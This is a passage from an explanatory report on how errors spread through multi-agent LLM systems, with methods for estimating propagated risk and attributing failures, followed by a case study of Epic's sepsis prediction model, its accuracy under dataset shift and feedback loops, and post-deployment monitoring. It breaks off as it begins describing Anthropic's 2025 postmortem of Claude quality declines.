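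Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive all three checks, which multiplies the shares that each check misses: 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106. The measured figure was 0.162, and they attribute the gap to differences in how agents format numbers. A larger problem is that the formula assumes the checks are independent, which they clearly were not. The first check caught 75.4 percent of the errors and all three together caught 76.9 percent, so the second and third found almost nothing that the first had missed.

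The third check's detection rate of 10.7 percent seems to be a share of all 346 errors, only about a quarter of which were still in the text by then. It therefore doesn't show that 89 percent of errors in prose are undetectable. The advice to put the first check right after the first agent still stands, because most detections occurred there.

### Predicting the spread from local tests

Injecting every kind of error into every arrangement of agents would take an enormous number of runs. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the effect on a whole system from measurements of the individual agents. Their method is called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents, or REPA:

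1. They run the system twice on the same question with the same settings, once normally and once with an inserted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.
2. From many such pairs, they fit two matrices for each agent. The input matrix A describes how changes in earlier agents' outputs combine in this agent's input. The response matrix M describes how a change in the input affects the output.
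3. They multiply the matrices along every path from the inserted error to the final answer, and add up the paths.

With a single channel, each matrix is just a number, and the method is easy to follow by hand. In an invented example, a researcher sends its findings to a checker and a writer, and the checker also reports to the writer. An error of size 0.5 enters the researcher's input:

| Agent | Change in input | Response | Change in output |
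|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Checker | 1.0 × 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Writer | 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.306 |

The direct path from researcher to writer contributes 0.216 of the final change, and the path through the checker contributes 0.090. An engineer who wants to limit the damage should therefore look at the direct path first.

With four channels, each response is a four-by-four matrix, so a factual error in the input can lead to irrelevant content in the output. The general formula is:

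final change = C (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M B z

Here z is the inserted error, B brings it into the agents' inputs, and M applies their responses. Each further power of W carries the change across one more handoff, up to L, the length of the longest path, and C selects the final answer. If agents talk in rounds, each turn counts as a separate agent, so the diagram has no loops. The result measures how much the content changes, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

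Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, including a simple chain, a vote and a debate, with three Qwen models. They compared it with a direct regression, which fits one matrix from the inserted error straight to the final answer. Rank correlation is 1 when the predicted and measured orders are identical, and the average error is on the observer's scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Rank correlation, direct | Rank correlation, REPA | Average error, direct | Average error, REPA |
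|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

REPA is much better at ranking conditions by how strongly errors spread, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the test to ten sets of questions. For questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39. An engineer could use REPA to choose between two workflows, but not to guarantee a particular error rate.

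Two features of the experiment probably make REPA look better than it is. Its predictions used information about where the error entered the system, which the direct regression didn't have. The observer's instructions in these tests also contained details of the inserted error, along with an order not to treat them as evidence.

When every agent that read the task material received the same factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In one densely connected workflow, accuracy dropped from 38 to 8 percent. The effect of the shared error resembles the common-cause failures in the Waymo case. Agents can often outvote or correct one agent that has bad information, but if they all start from the same false document, none of them has a correct version to compare it with. The largest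 model, which scored best in every workflow before the error was injected, still lost 21 to 33 points.

### Separating the source of a fault from its effects

The same model can also be used to trace a failure back to its source. If a researcher agent stops working, the analyst that depends on it will also produce nothing useful, and both will look broken. REPA estimates how much of each agent's decline comes from the agents before it and subtracts that part. Suppose both agents' performance drops by 1.0, and in earlier tests the analyst normally lost 0.9 when the researcher failed. That leaves only 0.1 of the analyst's decline unexplained, so the researcher is the more likely source.

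Yu and colleagues tested this by disabling one agent. REPA identified it in 77 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a method that compared each agent's behaviour with normal. False alarms fell from 23 to 5 percent. Yu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and the caution is warranted because the disabled agent was always the first in the workflow, so a rule that always blamed the first agent would have scored 100 percent.

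A repair experiment gives somewhat better support because it included faults elsewhere. With some agents disabled, accuracy was about 17 percent. Restoring the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31 percent, close to the healthy system's 32 percent.

Precise estimates require many measurements per agent. In a separate test, increasing the number from five to 100 reduced the spread of the estimates to about a fifth of its original size, and another 50 reduced it only slightly more. The results come from one family of models and fixed workflows, so a system whose agents choose their own partners would need new tests.

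### How much risk an agent inherits

Paired runs suit a laboratory, but a working system has only one run to go on, and nobody knows yet which outputs are wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate each agent's risk of error during the run from its own doubt and the risk in the messages it received:

risk = 1 − (1 − own doubt) × Π (1 − acceptance × sender's risk)

The product covers every sender. Acceptance is the receiving agent's own report, from 0 to 1, of how much it relied on a message. This formula is a noisy-OR rule, which treats an output as wrong if the agent makes its own error or adopts an error from at least one sender.

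In one of the paper's examples, three agents work out how many hours each of four painters worked, and a fourth agent summarises their answers. The right answer is 189 hours, but two agents wrongly divide it by four:

| Sender | Answer | Risk | Acceptance | Chance of passing on an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths agent | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Science agent | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
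| Code agent | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The summariser selected 47.25 and reported an uncertainty of only 0.10. The rule gives a combined uncertainty of 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469, which would justify rechecking the answer.

On a simple chain, the noisy-OR rule is the same as the model with correction at the start of this section. An agent with an own doubt of 0.02 and an acceptance of 0.898 errs 2 percent of the time after a correct input and 90 percent after a wrong one. Risk can fall along the chain when agents reject errors, but an agent's risk can never be lower than its own doubt, and a riskier input can never reduce it.

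The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding inherited risk raised AUROC in most of the tests and lowered it in a few, with a median gain of about 7 percent for final answers. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents that answered medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791.

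The acceptance reports predicted whether receivers would repeat a sender's error. When a sender was wrong, receivers with the lowest reported acceptance repeated the error 5 percent of the time, and those with the highest repeated it 97 percent of the time. Yet fixing every acceptance at 1 lowered the final scores' AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the benefit came from counting the senders' risk. The rule assumes that senders fail independently, which is doubtful in the painters example, where two agents made the same mistake.

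Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow a wrong input to lower the receiver's risk. The reasoning is that an agent that spots an error and rejects it has probably worked through the problem. If it rejects a correct message, that is a bad sign. Their method, IE-Prop, reads the exchange between two agents and estimates two numbers: the effect on the receiver's risk if the sender was right, and the effect if the sender was wrong. It weights them by the sender's risk r and adds the result to the receiver's own evidence:

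log-odds of error = own evidence + Σ [(1 − r) × effect if right + r × effect if wrong]

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so −2 corresponds to a risk of 12 percent. Suppose a receiver starts at −2 and rejects a message from a sender with a risk of 0.8. If the effects are +0.5 and −1.0, the adjustment is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.0 = −0.7, and the receiver's risk falls to 6 percent. The noisy-OR rule with an acceptance of 0.1 would instead raise the risk from 12 to 19 percent.

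IE-Prop's AUROC was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a similar method that used only the receiver's uncertainty and text. In simple chains, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. IE-Prop could also detect new errors that receivers made after a correct message. On medical questions where the sender was right, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.88, depending on the model.

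The tests used only Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. The noisy-OR rule did best in several comparisons at the largest of these sizes. In a chain that solved maths problems, with token entropy as the local signal, it scored 0.783 and IE-Prop scored 0.723. IE-Prop's advantage may shrink as agents' own signals improve, but three small models are too few to tell. IE-Prop also needs training on runs with known answers and scores records of finished runs, whereas PropUQ-MAS needs no training and can raise an alarm while the agents are still working.

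### One score for the whole run

A person who supervises many runs may want a single uncertainty score for each. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, found that standard uncertainty measures became less reliable when applied to the final answer of a group of agents, even though the group's answers were more accurate than a single model's. Their score therefore averages the log-probability of every output in the discussion. It also adjusts for the agents' influence on each other, giving less weight to a change in an agent's confidence if the agent revised its answer after reading the outputs of less confident agents.

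The following AUROC figures, in percent, are averages over five sets of questions and two ways of organising the agents:

| Model | Best standard measure | Average over all outputs | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0 | 70.3 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.9 | 71.5 | 74.0 |

Roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from including the whole discussion. The adjustment treats confident agents as credible, so a confidently wrong agent can still mislead it. The score adds up log-probabilities over all the words of an answer, so it may partly reflect length and count long answers as doubtful. On programming tasks it stayed between 57 and 65 percent.

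### Doubt that disappears between agents

An agent that is unsure between two figures usually has to write down one of them. If it gives one figure a 51 percent chance and the other 49, its message may be identical to that of an agent that was 99 percent sure. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision is passed on as a clear sentence or a valid command and the next agent trusts it too much. The same thing happened in the Uber car, where the planner used the current label but received no measure of its uncertainty.

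Shi and colleagues argue that a confidence score is too crude a remedy because it doesn't show what the model is uncertain about. For example, an agent should ask the user if it is unclear which company a question refers to, but search again if its evidence is weak. They propose attaching part of the first model's internal state to its message. In the simplest version, a small program computes a risk score from that state. A richer version converts the state into a few vectors that the next model receives along with the text, and the fullest version passes the internal activations directly.

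They tested part of this idea with a small Qwen model and questions that require evidence from several documents. They measured the model's true uncertainty by semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, and compared how well different kinds of message revealed it. Internal states revealed it better than the answer alone, a confidence score or a written description of the doubt.

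This shows that a model's internal states contain information about its uncertainty that its text omits. It is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because semantic entropy misses any error that a model repeats consistently. An agent that receives better information also may not make better decisions. In the driving research described earlier, a forecaster learned to ignore the uncertainty it received until its training penalised overconfidence.

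Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need compatible models on both sides and access to their internals, and that people can't easily read the result. For many systems, an easier first step would be to send each claim with its source and any serious alternative. In the financial pipeline, a link to the original filing would have let the reviewer check Boeing's costs even if the first agent had been entirely confident.

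### False claims in a group discussion

In a group that talks in rounds, an agent can hear its own error repeated by others and take this as confirmation. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with a model like those for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ be the chance that agent i relies on a particular false claim. In the next round it becomes:

sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π (1 − β sⱼ)]

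The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The adoption rate β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from one other agent that relies on it, and the product covers every agent j whose messages the agent reads. A claim that starts with very few agents will spread if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. This eigenvalue measures how densely the group is connected, and it equals n − 1 if all n agents read one another.

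Xie and colleagues fitted the two rates to experiments with different layouts:

| Layout | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Share of agents relying on the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

If five agents in the decentralised layout all read one another, β × ρ would be 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. No recovery rate can exceed 1, so better self-correction alone could not stop the early growth. Engineers would have to cut connections or make agents slower to adopt claims.

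In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the threshold rule never predicts growth, yet an error at the start can still reach every agent once. The curves match the data closely, but each layout had its own fitted rates, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict how errors spread in a new group.

These recovery rates are far lower than one would expect from the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, where unsupported claims became less common. However, Xie and colleagues tracked which agents relied on one planted claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. An agent may fix many weak claims and still leave a planted one unchanged.

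To track claims in practice, Xie and colleagues add a layer that handles messages between agents and records which earlier messages each claim came from. A simple text search would lose track of claims because agents reword what they read. The layer intervenes when it detects a harmful spread, and the planted error stayed out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. The layer leaves the agents and their connections unchanged, so engineers could add it to an existing system.

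### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding the decisive error in a failed run so that engineers know what to fix. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The first visible symptom may appear much later, such as an impossible growth rate in a finished report.

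The two common measures of success are step accuracy, which requires finding the exact step, and agent accuracy, which requires finding only the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is coarser because an agent can act many times in one run. With four agents and 50 steps, a random guess would find the right agent about a quarter of the time and the right step 2 percent of the time.

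An early benchmark from 2025, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from two agent systems that used GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the newer benchmark's makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This identifies the decisive step with much more certainty than having someone judge it afterwards. The discarded runs, in which the system succeeded despite the error, would be just as useful for measuring how often agents correct mistakes.

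*DeFA* (2026) reports that a simple method that examines one step at a time finds the exact step containing the error in 66 to 72 percent of the text runs in Who&When Pro, depending on the model. DeFA's method, which links each step to its sources and later effects, does better on these runs, but its step accuracy reached only 52.7 percent in another test. Injected errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves, because they interrupt a run that was otherwise sound. Identifying the kind of error is harder than finding it, and DeFA's method did so correctly in only 34 to 41 percent of the Pro runs.

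Searching long records takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues propose CoLFA, which starts from the final answer and works backwards. It keeps every step by the agent that gave the answer, then follows handoffs and repeated numbers or names back to the agent that supplied its information. It then adds the steps in which other agents provided instructions or data. A language model reads these steps in detail, along with a short overview of the rest, and picks the decisive step.

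In tests with two models on Who&When and LongRCA, CoLFA was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method and processed 66 to 90 percent less text. The reduction in text is much clearer than the accuracy gain, which is small and, on LongRCA, has 95 percent confidence intervals that begin less than half a point above zero. The model can choose only among the steps CoLFA selects, so it will miss the decisive error if an agent other than the one that gave the answer made it and no handoff or repeated detail leads back to that step.

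At this level of accuracy, engineers should treat the result as a suggestion and test it by correcting the step and running the rest again. One successful rerun proves little, because agents can give different answers each time. Suppose 6 of 20 reruns from the same point succeed without the correction, and 16 of 20 succeed with it. The increase from 30 to 80 percent is good evidence that the step mattered, though the four remaining failures need a separate explanation.

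## A hospital sepsis alert: accuracy that changes with place, time and use

A model can become less accurate after launch even if nobody changes it, because the patients it scores and the people who use it change. Sepsis alerts show how hard this is to measure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

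### The developer's figures and Michigan's

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of measurements with a limit on the size of the weights. Epic fitted it to data from three health systems, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication.

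Epic reported that its model ranked patients who develop sepsis above those who don't with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they called the first independent test of the model, based on about 38,500 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but caught only 33 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the alerts were right, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 cases in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time.

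Much of the gap in AUROC comes from what Epic and the University of Michigan team counted as sepsis, and when. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Under Epic's method, a model can score well by flagging cases that doctors have just noticed, which gives them no new information.

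Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. The threshold doesn't explain the result, because moving it trades missed cases against false alerts but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases than the 67 percent missed at Michigan's setting.

### More alerts for fewer patients

In April 2020, Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case:

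| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on average, but the absence of healthier patients can explain at most part of the higher alert rate. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose data looked more like sepsis.

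Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Version 1 had fixed weights, so an update by the developer cannot have caused them.

### Three kinds of change

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines dataset shift as a difference between training and use in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and the outcome. With x for a patient's measurements and y for whether the patient develops sepsis, this distribution splits in two ways:

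P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Each kind of shift changes one part and leaves its partner alone:

| Change | What stays the same | Example | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, P(x) | Risk for given measurements | More elderly patients | Yes, in the measurements |
| Frequency of disease, P(y) | How patients with and without sepsis look | More infections in winter | Partly, if that assumption holds |
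| Relation of measurements to disease, P(y given x) | The mix of measurements | A drug that lowers fever but not the risk of sepsis becomes common, while other illnesses keep the overall number of fevers the same | No |

In practice several changes usually happen together. COVID-19 may have brought all three. Any of them can also break the guarantee of conformal prediction.

Some arithmetic explains the second row. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of the others. If 6 percent of patients have sepsis, it flags 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 94 = 13 percent of all patients, and 28 percent of its alerts are right. If sepsis falls to 2 percent of patients, the model flags 11 percent of all patients, and 11 percent of its alerts are right. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, falls by more than half, while the number of alerts falls only slightly.

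An analyst who trusts the 60 and 10 percent can work backwards from the share of patients with an alert:

frequency of sepsis = (share with an alert − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10)

When the model flags 11 percent of patients, the formula correctly gives a sepsis frequency of 2 percent. But suppose a new virus makes more patients without sepsis look septic, and the model now flags 12 percent of patients without sepsis. If sepsis is still at 6 percent, the model flags about 15 percent of all patients, and the formula gives a frequency of 10 percent. The hospital would mistake the model's lower accuracy for a sepsis outbreak.

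Alert volume is still worth watching because it is available every day. In the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9 to 15 percent by the second week after the first COVID-19 case. Such a rise doesn't show what went wrong, but it is a good reason to start checking patients' outcomes.

Moving a model to another hospital can cause the same shifts as the passage of time. Version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

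### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of infection and organ failure. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Those counts come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently, meaning that it produced scores but clinicians didn't see them. So did Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical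 Prediction Model of Sepsis*, though without training it on local records. The precision figures below are for thresholds that catch roughly 60 percent of cases:

| Study of version 2 | Setting | AUROC per hospital visit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals in one system | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals in one system | 0.86 | 14.5% |

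Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, though most of its alerts are still false. At the four health systems, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14 percent. Version 2 also scored higher in an earlier test in one emergency department, published in 2025, with 0.90 against 0.77 for version 1.

The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or get more alerts than its staff could handle. Michigan also had to leave out 30 percent of its sepsis cases because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the model gave no usable warning for those patients.

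The definition of sepsis still matters. When Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same hospital visits, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 percent.

A more basic problem, according to Tuttle and colleagues, is that calculating AUROC per visit overstates the model's accuracy. This method uses only the highest score from each visit, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else, whereas staff have to respond to alerts as they come. When the researchers instead tested the model's hourly predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. A common remedy for alert fatigue is to silence each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. This lowered the average AUROC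 further to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

The other two studies also scored individual predictions and got much better results, between 0.75 and 0.86 for horizons of 4 to 12 hours. Local training may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues probably also used a harder test. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which compares only patients at the same stage of their stay.

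### A chart that adds up small changes

A single validation soon goes out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Hospitals therefore need a way to distinguish a gradual decline in accuracy from chance variation in weekly results.

A cumulative-sum control chart, or CUSUM, does this by adding up shortfalls. Suppose a hospital group checks 100 alerted patients every week and normally finds that 10 of them developed sepsis. It wants to know if the number falls to 7. The chart follows this rule:

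S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + m − x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of true alerts in week t, m is the normal number (10), and k is an allowance for chance, usually half of the change to be detected (1.5). S starts at zero. Each week adds 8.5 − x_t, but the sum never drops below zero, so a run of good weeks can't build up credit that would hide a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. In this invented series, precision drops in week 3:

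| Week | True alerts in 100 | Added to the sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6 | +2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 9 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 6 | +2.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 7 | +1.5 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 5 | +3.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 7 | +1.5 | 13.0 |

The alarm comes in week 7 with a limit of 6 and in week 10 with a limit of 12. No single week looks alarming, because the standard deviation of the weekly count is 3 and even the worst week is less than two standard deviations below normal.

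The choice of limit is a trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, the averages are roughly these:

| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a fall from 10 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |

Doubling the limit doubles the delay but makes false alarms almost nine times rarer. The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone only has to review 50 records, one false alarm every nine months is acceptable. If the alarm switches off the sepsis alert, the hospital will want the higher limit.

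The chart also depends on knowing outcomes. Staff may not learn whether an alert was right until days later, and for a model that predicts survival, the wait can be months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. This speeds up detection, but it can miss a change that affects only later deaths.

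### How a useful alert damages its own record

A CUSUM count can fall because the alert is helping to prevent sepsis, a possibility that factories, where control charts began, rarely have to consider. Suppose the model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without the alert. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 40 of the 100 cases. The records then show 60 cases among 200 alerts, so measured precision is 30 percent when it should be 50, and the chart would raise an alarm.

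Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They also describe the opposite loop. If a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors therefore withhold a scarce treatment from them, more of them will die and the model will look accurate. Retraining on the new records would make its predictions for such patients even more pessimistic.

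With sepsis, feedback can also push the measured precision up, because the Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on whether clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose that 20 of the 100 flagged patients who would not have developed sepsis have organ trouble from another cause, and the alert leads a doctor to order both. They now count as sepsis cases, so the records show 80 cases and measured precision is 40 percent. The two errors partly cancel, and neither is visible in the final figure. In their four-system study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 went live.

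*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* suggests that feedback might help explain results such as Michigan's low AUROC. But feedback can't plausibly explain how many cases the model missed. About 1,710 patients developed sepsis without an alert, so alerts can't have changed their treatment. For the model's true sensitivity to be 60 percent instead of 33, treatment prompted by its alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases. That is two thirds of all the cases it would then have correctly predicted, and early antibiotics are unlikely to prevent so many.

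### Estimating what would have happened

The surest way to measure the model's accuracy cleanly is to run it silently before launch, which does patients no harm because nobody relies on it yet. Once the alert is in use, a silent test means hiding it from staff. The four health systems could not test both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts.

A hospital can instead withhold a random sample of alerts and see what happens to those patients. In the example, every five alerts prevent one case of sepsis. Withholding 20 of the 200 alerts would therefore lead to about four preventable cases, and the estimate of precision would still be rough, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Withholding 100 would cut the error to 5 points but lead to about 20 preventable cases. If the alert doesn't work, withholding it does no harm, but the hospital doesn't know in advance whether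 it works. The case for withholding is strongest early on, when this is most uncertain, and weakens as evidence of a benefit grows.

Randomising whole wards or hospitals directly tests whether patients do better with the alert. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Comparing death rates before and after launch is cheaper, but the results are hard to interpret. One such comparison found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues consider that comparison prone to bias, partly because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

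Statistical corrections avoid withholding anything. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive this one:

true precision = measured precision − (effect of the model on the rate of disease) / (share of patients with an alert)

If the 200 flagged patients are among 1,000 in the hospital, preventing 40 cases has an effect of −0.04 on the rate of sepsis. True precision is then 0.30 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.50. But the hospital can't observe the prevented cases, so it has to estimate their number from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. If 160 more patients received treatment and it lowers each one's risk by 25 percentage points, it prevented 40 cases. If the real reduction is only 15 points, it prevented 24 cases and true precision is 0.42.

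The formula worked well in simulations, where Ansari and colleagues knew the right answer. It applies to models that make one prediction per patient, so it would need extending for a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead run a CUSUM chart on untreated patients only. They compare outcomes among patients with similar scores, since untreated patients mostly have low ones. The comparison is valid if doctors' treatment decisions for such patients are unrelated to who would have fallen ill without treatment. This is doubtful because doctors usually have information the model doesn't use, but the chart also works if the resulting bias stays constant over time. In the simulations, detection took longer when doctors trusted the model too much, because few high-risk patients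 then went untreated, leaving less evidence of whether its predictions were right.

### How often hospitals check

In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, according to ASTP, the government's health technology office. Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 82 percent of those hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 79 percent evaluated or monitored them after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, puts monitoring that year at only 58 percent and adds that most of these hospitals had no continuous check for drift.

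The two figures may differ because researchers counted hospitals differently. The survey asked what proportion of a hospital's models had been through each kind of evaluation, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts only hospitals that answered "most or all". A hospital that monitors one model in ten would count under the looser measure but not the stricter one. Neither figure shows whether the monitoring could detect a decline, or whether anyone allowed for the effects of treatment.

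Regulators ask for little of this monitoring so far. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for monitoring after launch. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide it.

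A written plan can still go wrong if it doesn't account for how treatment changes measured accuracy. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with quarterly reviews. The hospital must validate the model again if disease frequency shifts by more than 10 percent or the AUROC drops below 0.72. These triggers are sensible when nobody acts on the model's output, but an alert that prevents enough cases could set off either one. Reviewers should therefore first check how many of the flagged patients received treatment.

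## Claude and ChatGPT: declines in quality that tests missed

A hospital can eventually check a sepsis alert against what happened to the patient, but a company that runs a chatbot usually has no such record and has to judge from test scores and complaints whether the answers have become worse. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, twice took weeks to explain a decline that users had already noticed, first in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Both faults were outside the model itself. The first was in the servers and software that run Claude, and the second was in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work on a programmer's files.

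### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the 2025 decline to three overlapping faults. The first began on August 5, when some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for a coming feature that would let the model take in up to a million tokens at once. At first, this affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

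Two more faults arrived in the last week of August:

| Fault | Began | Models | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
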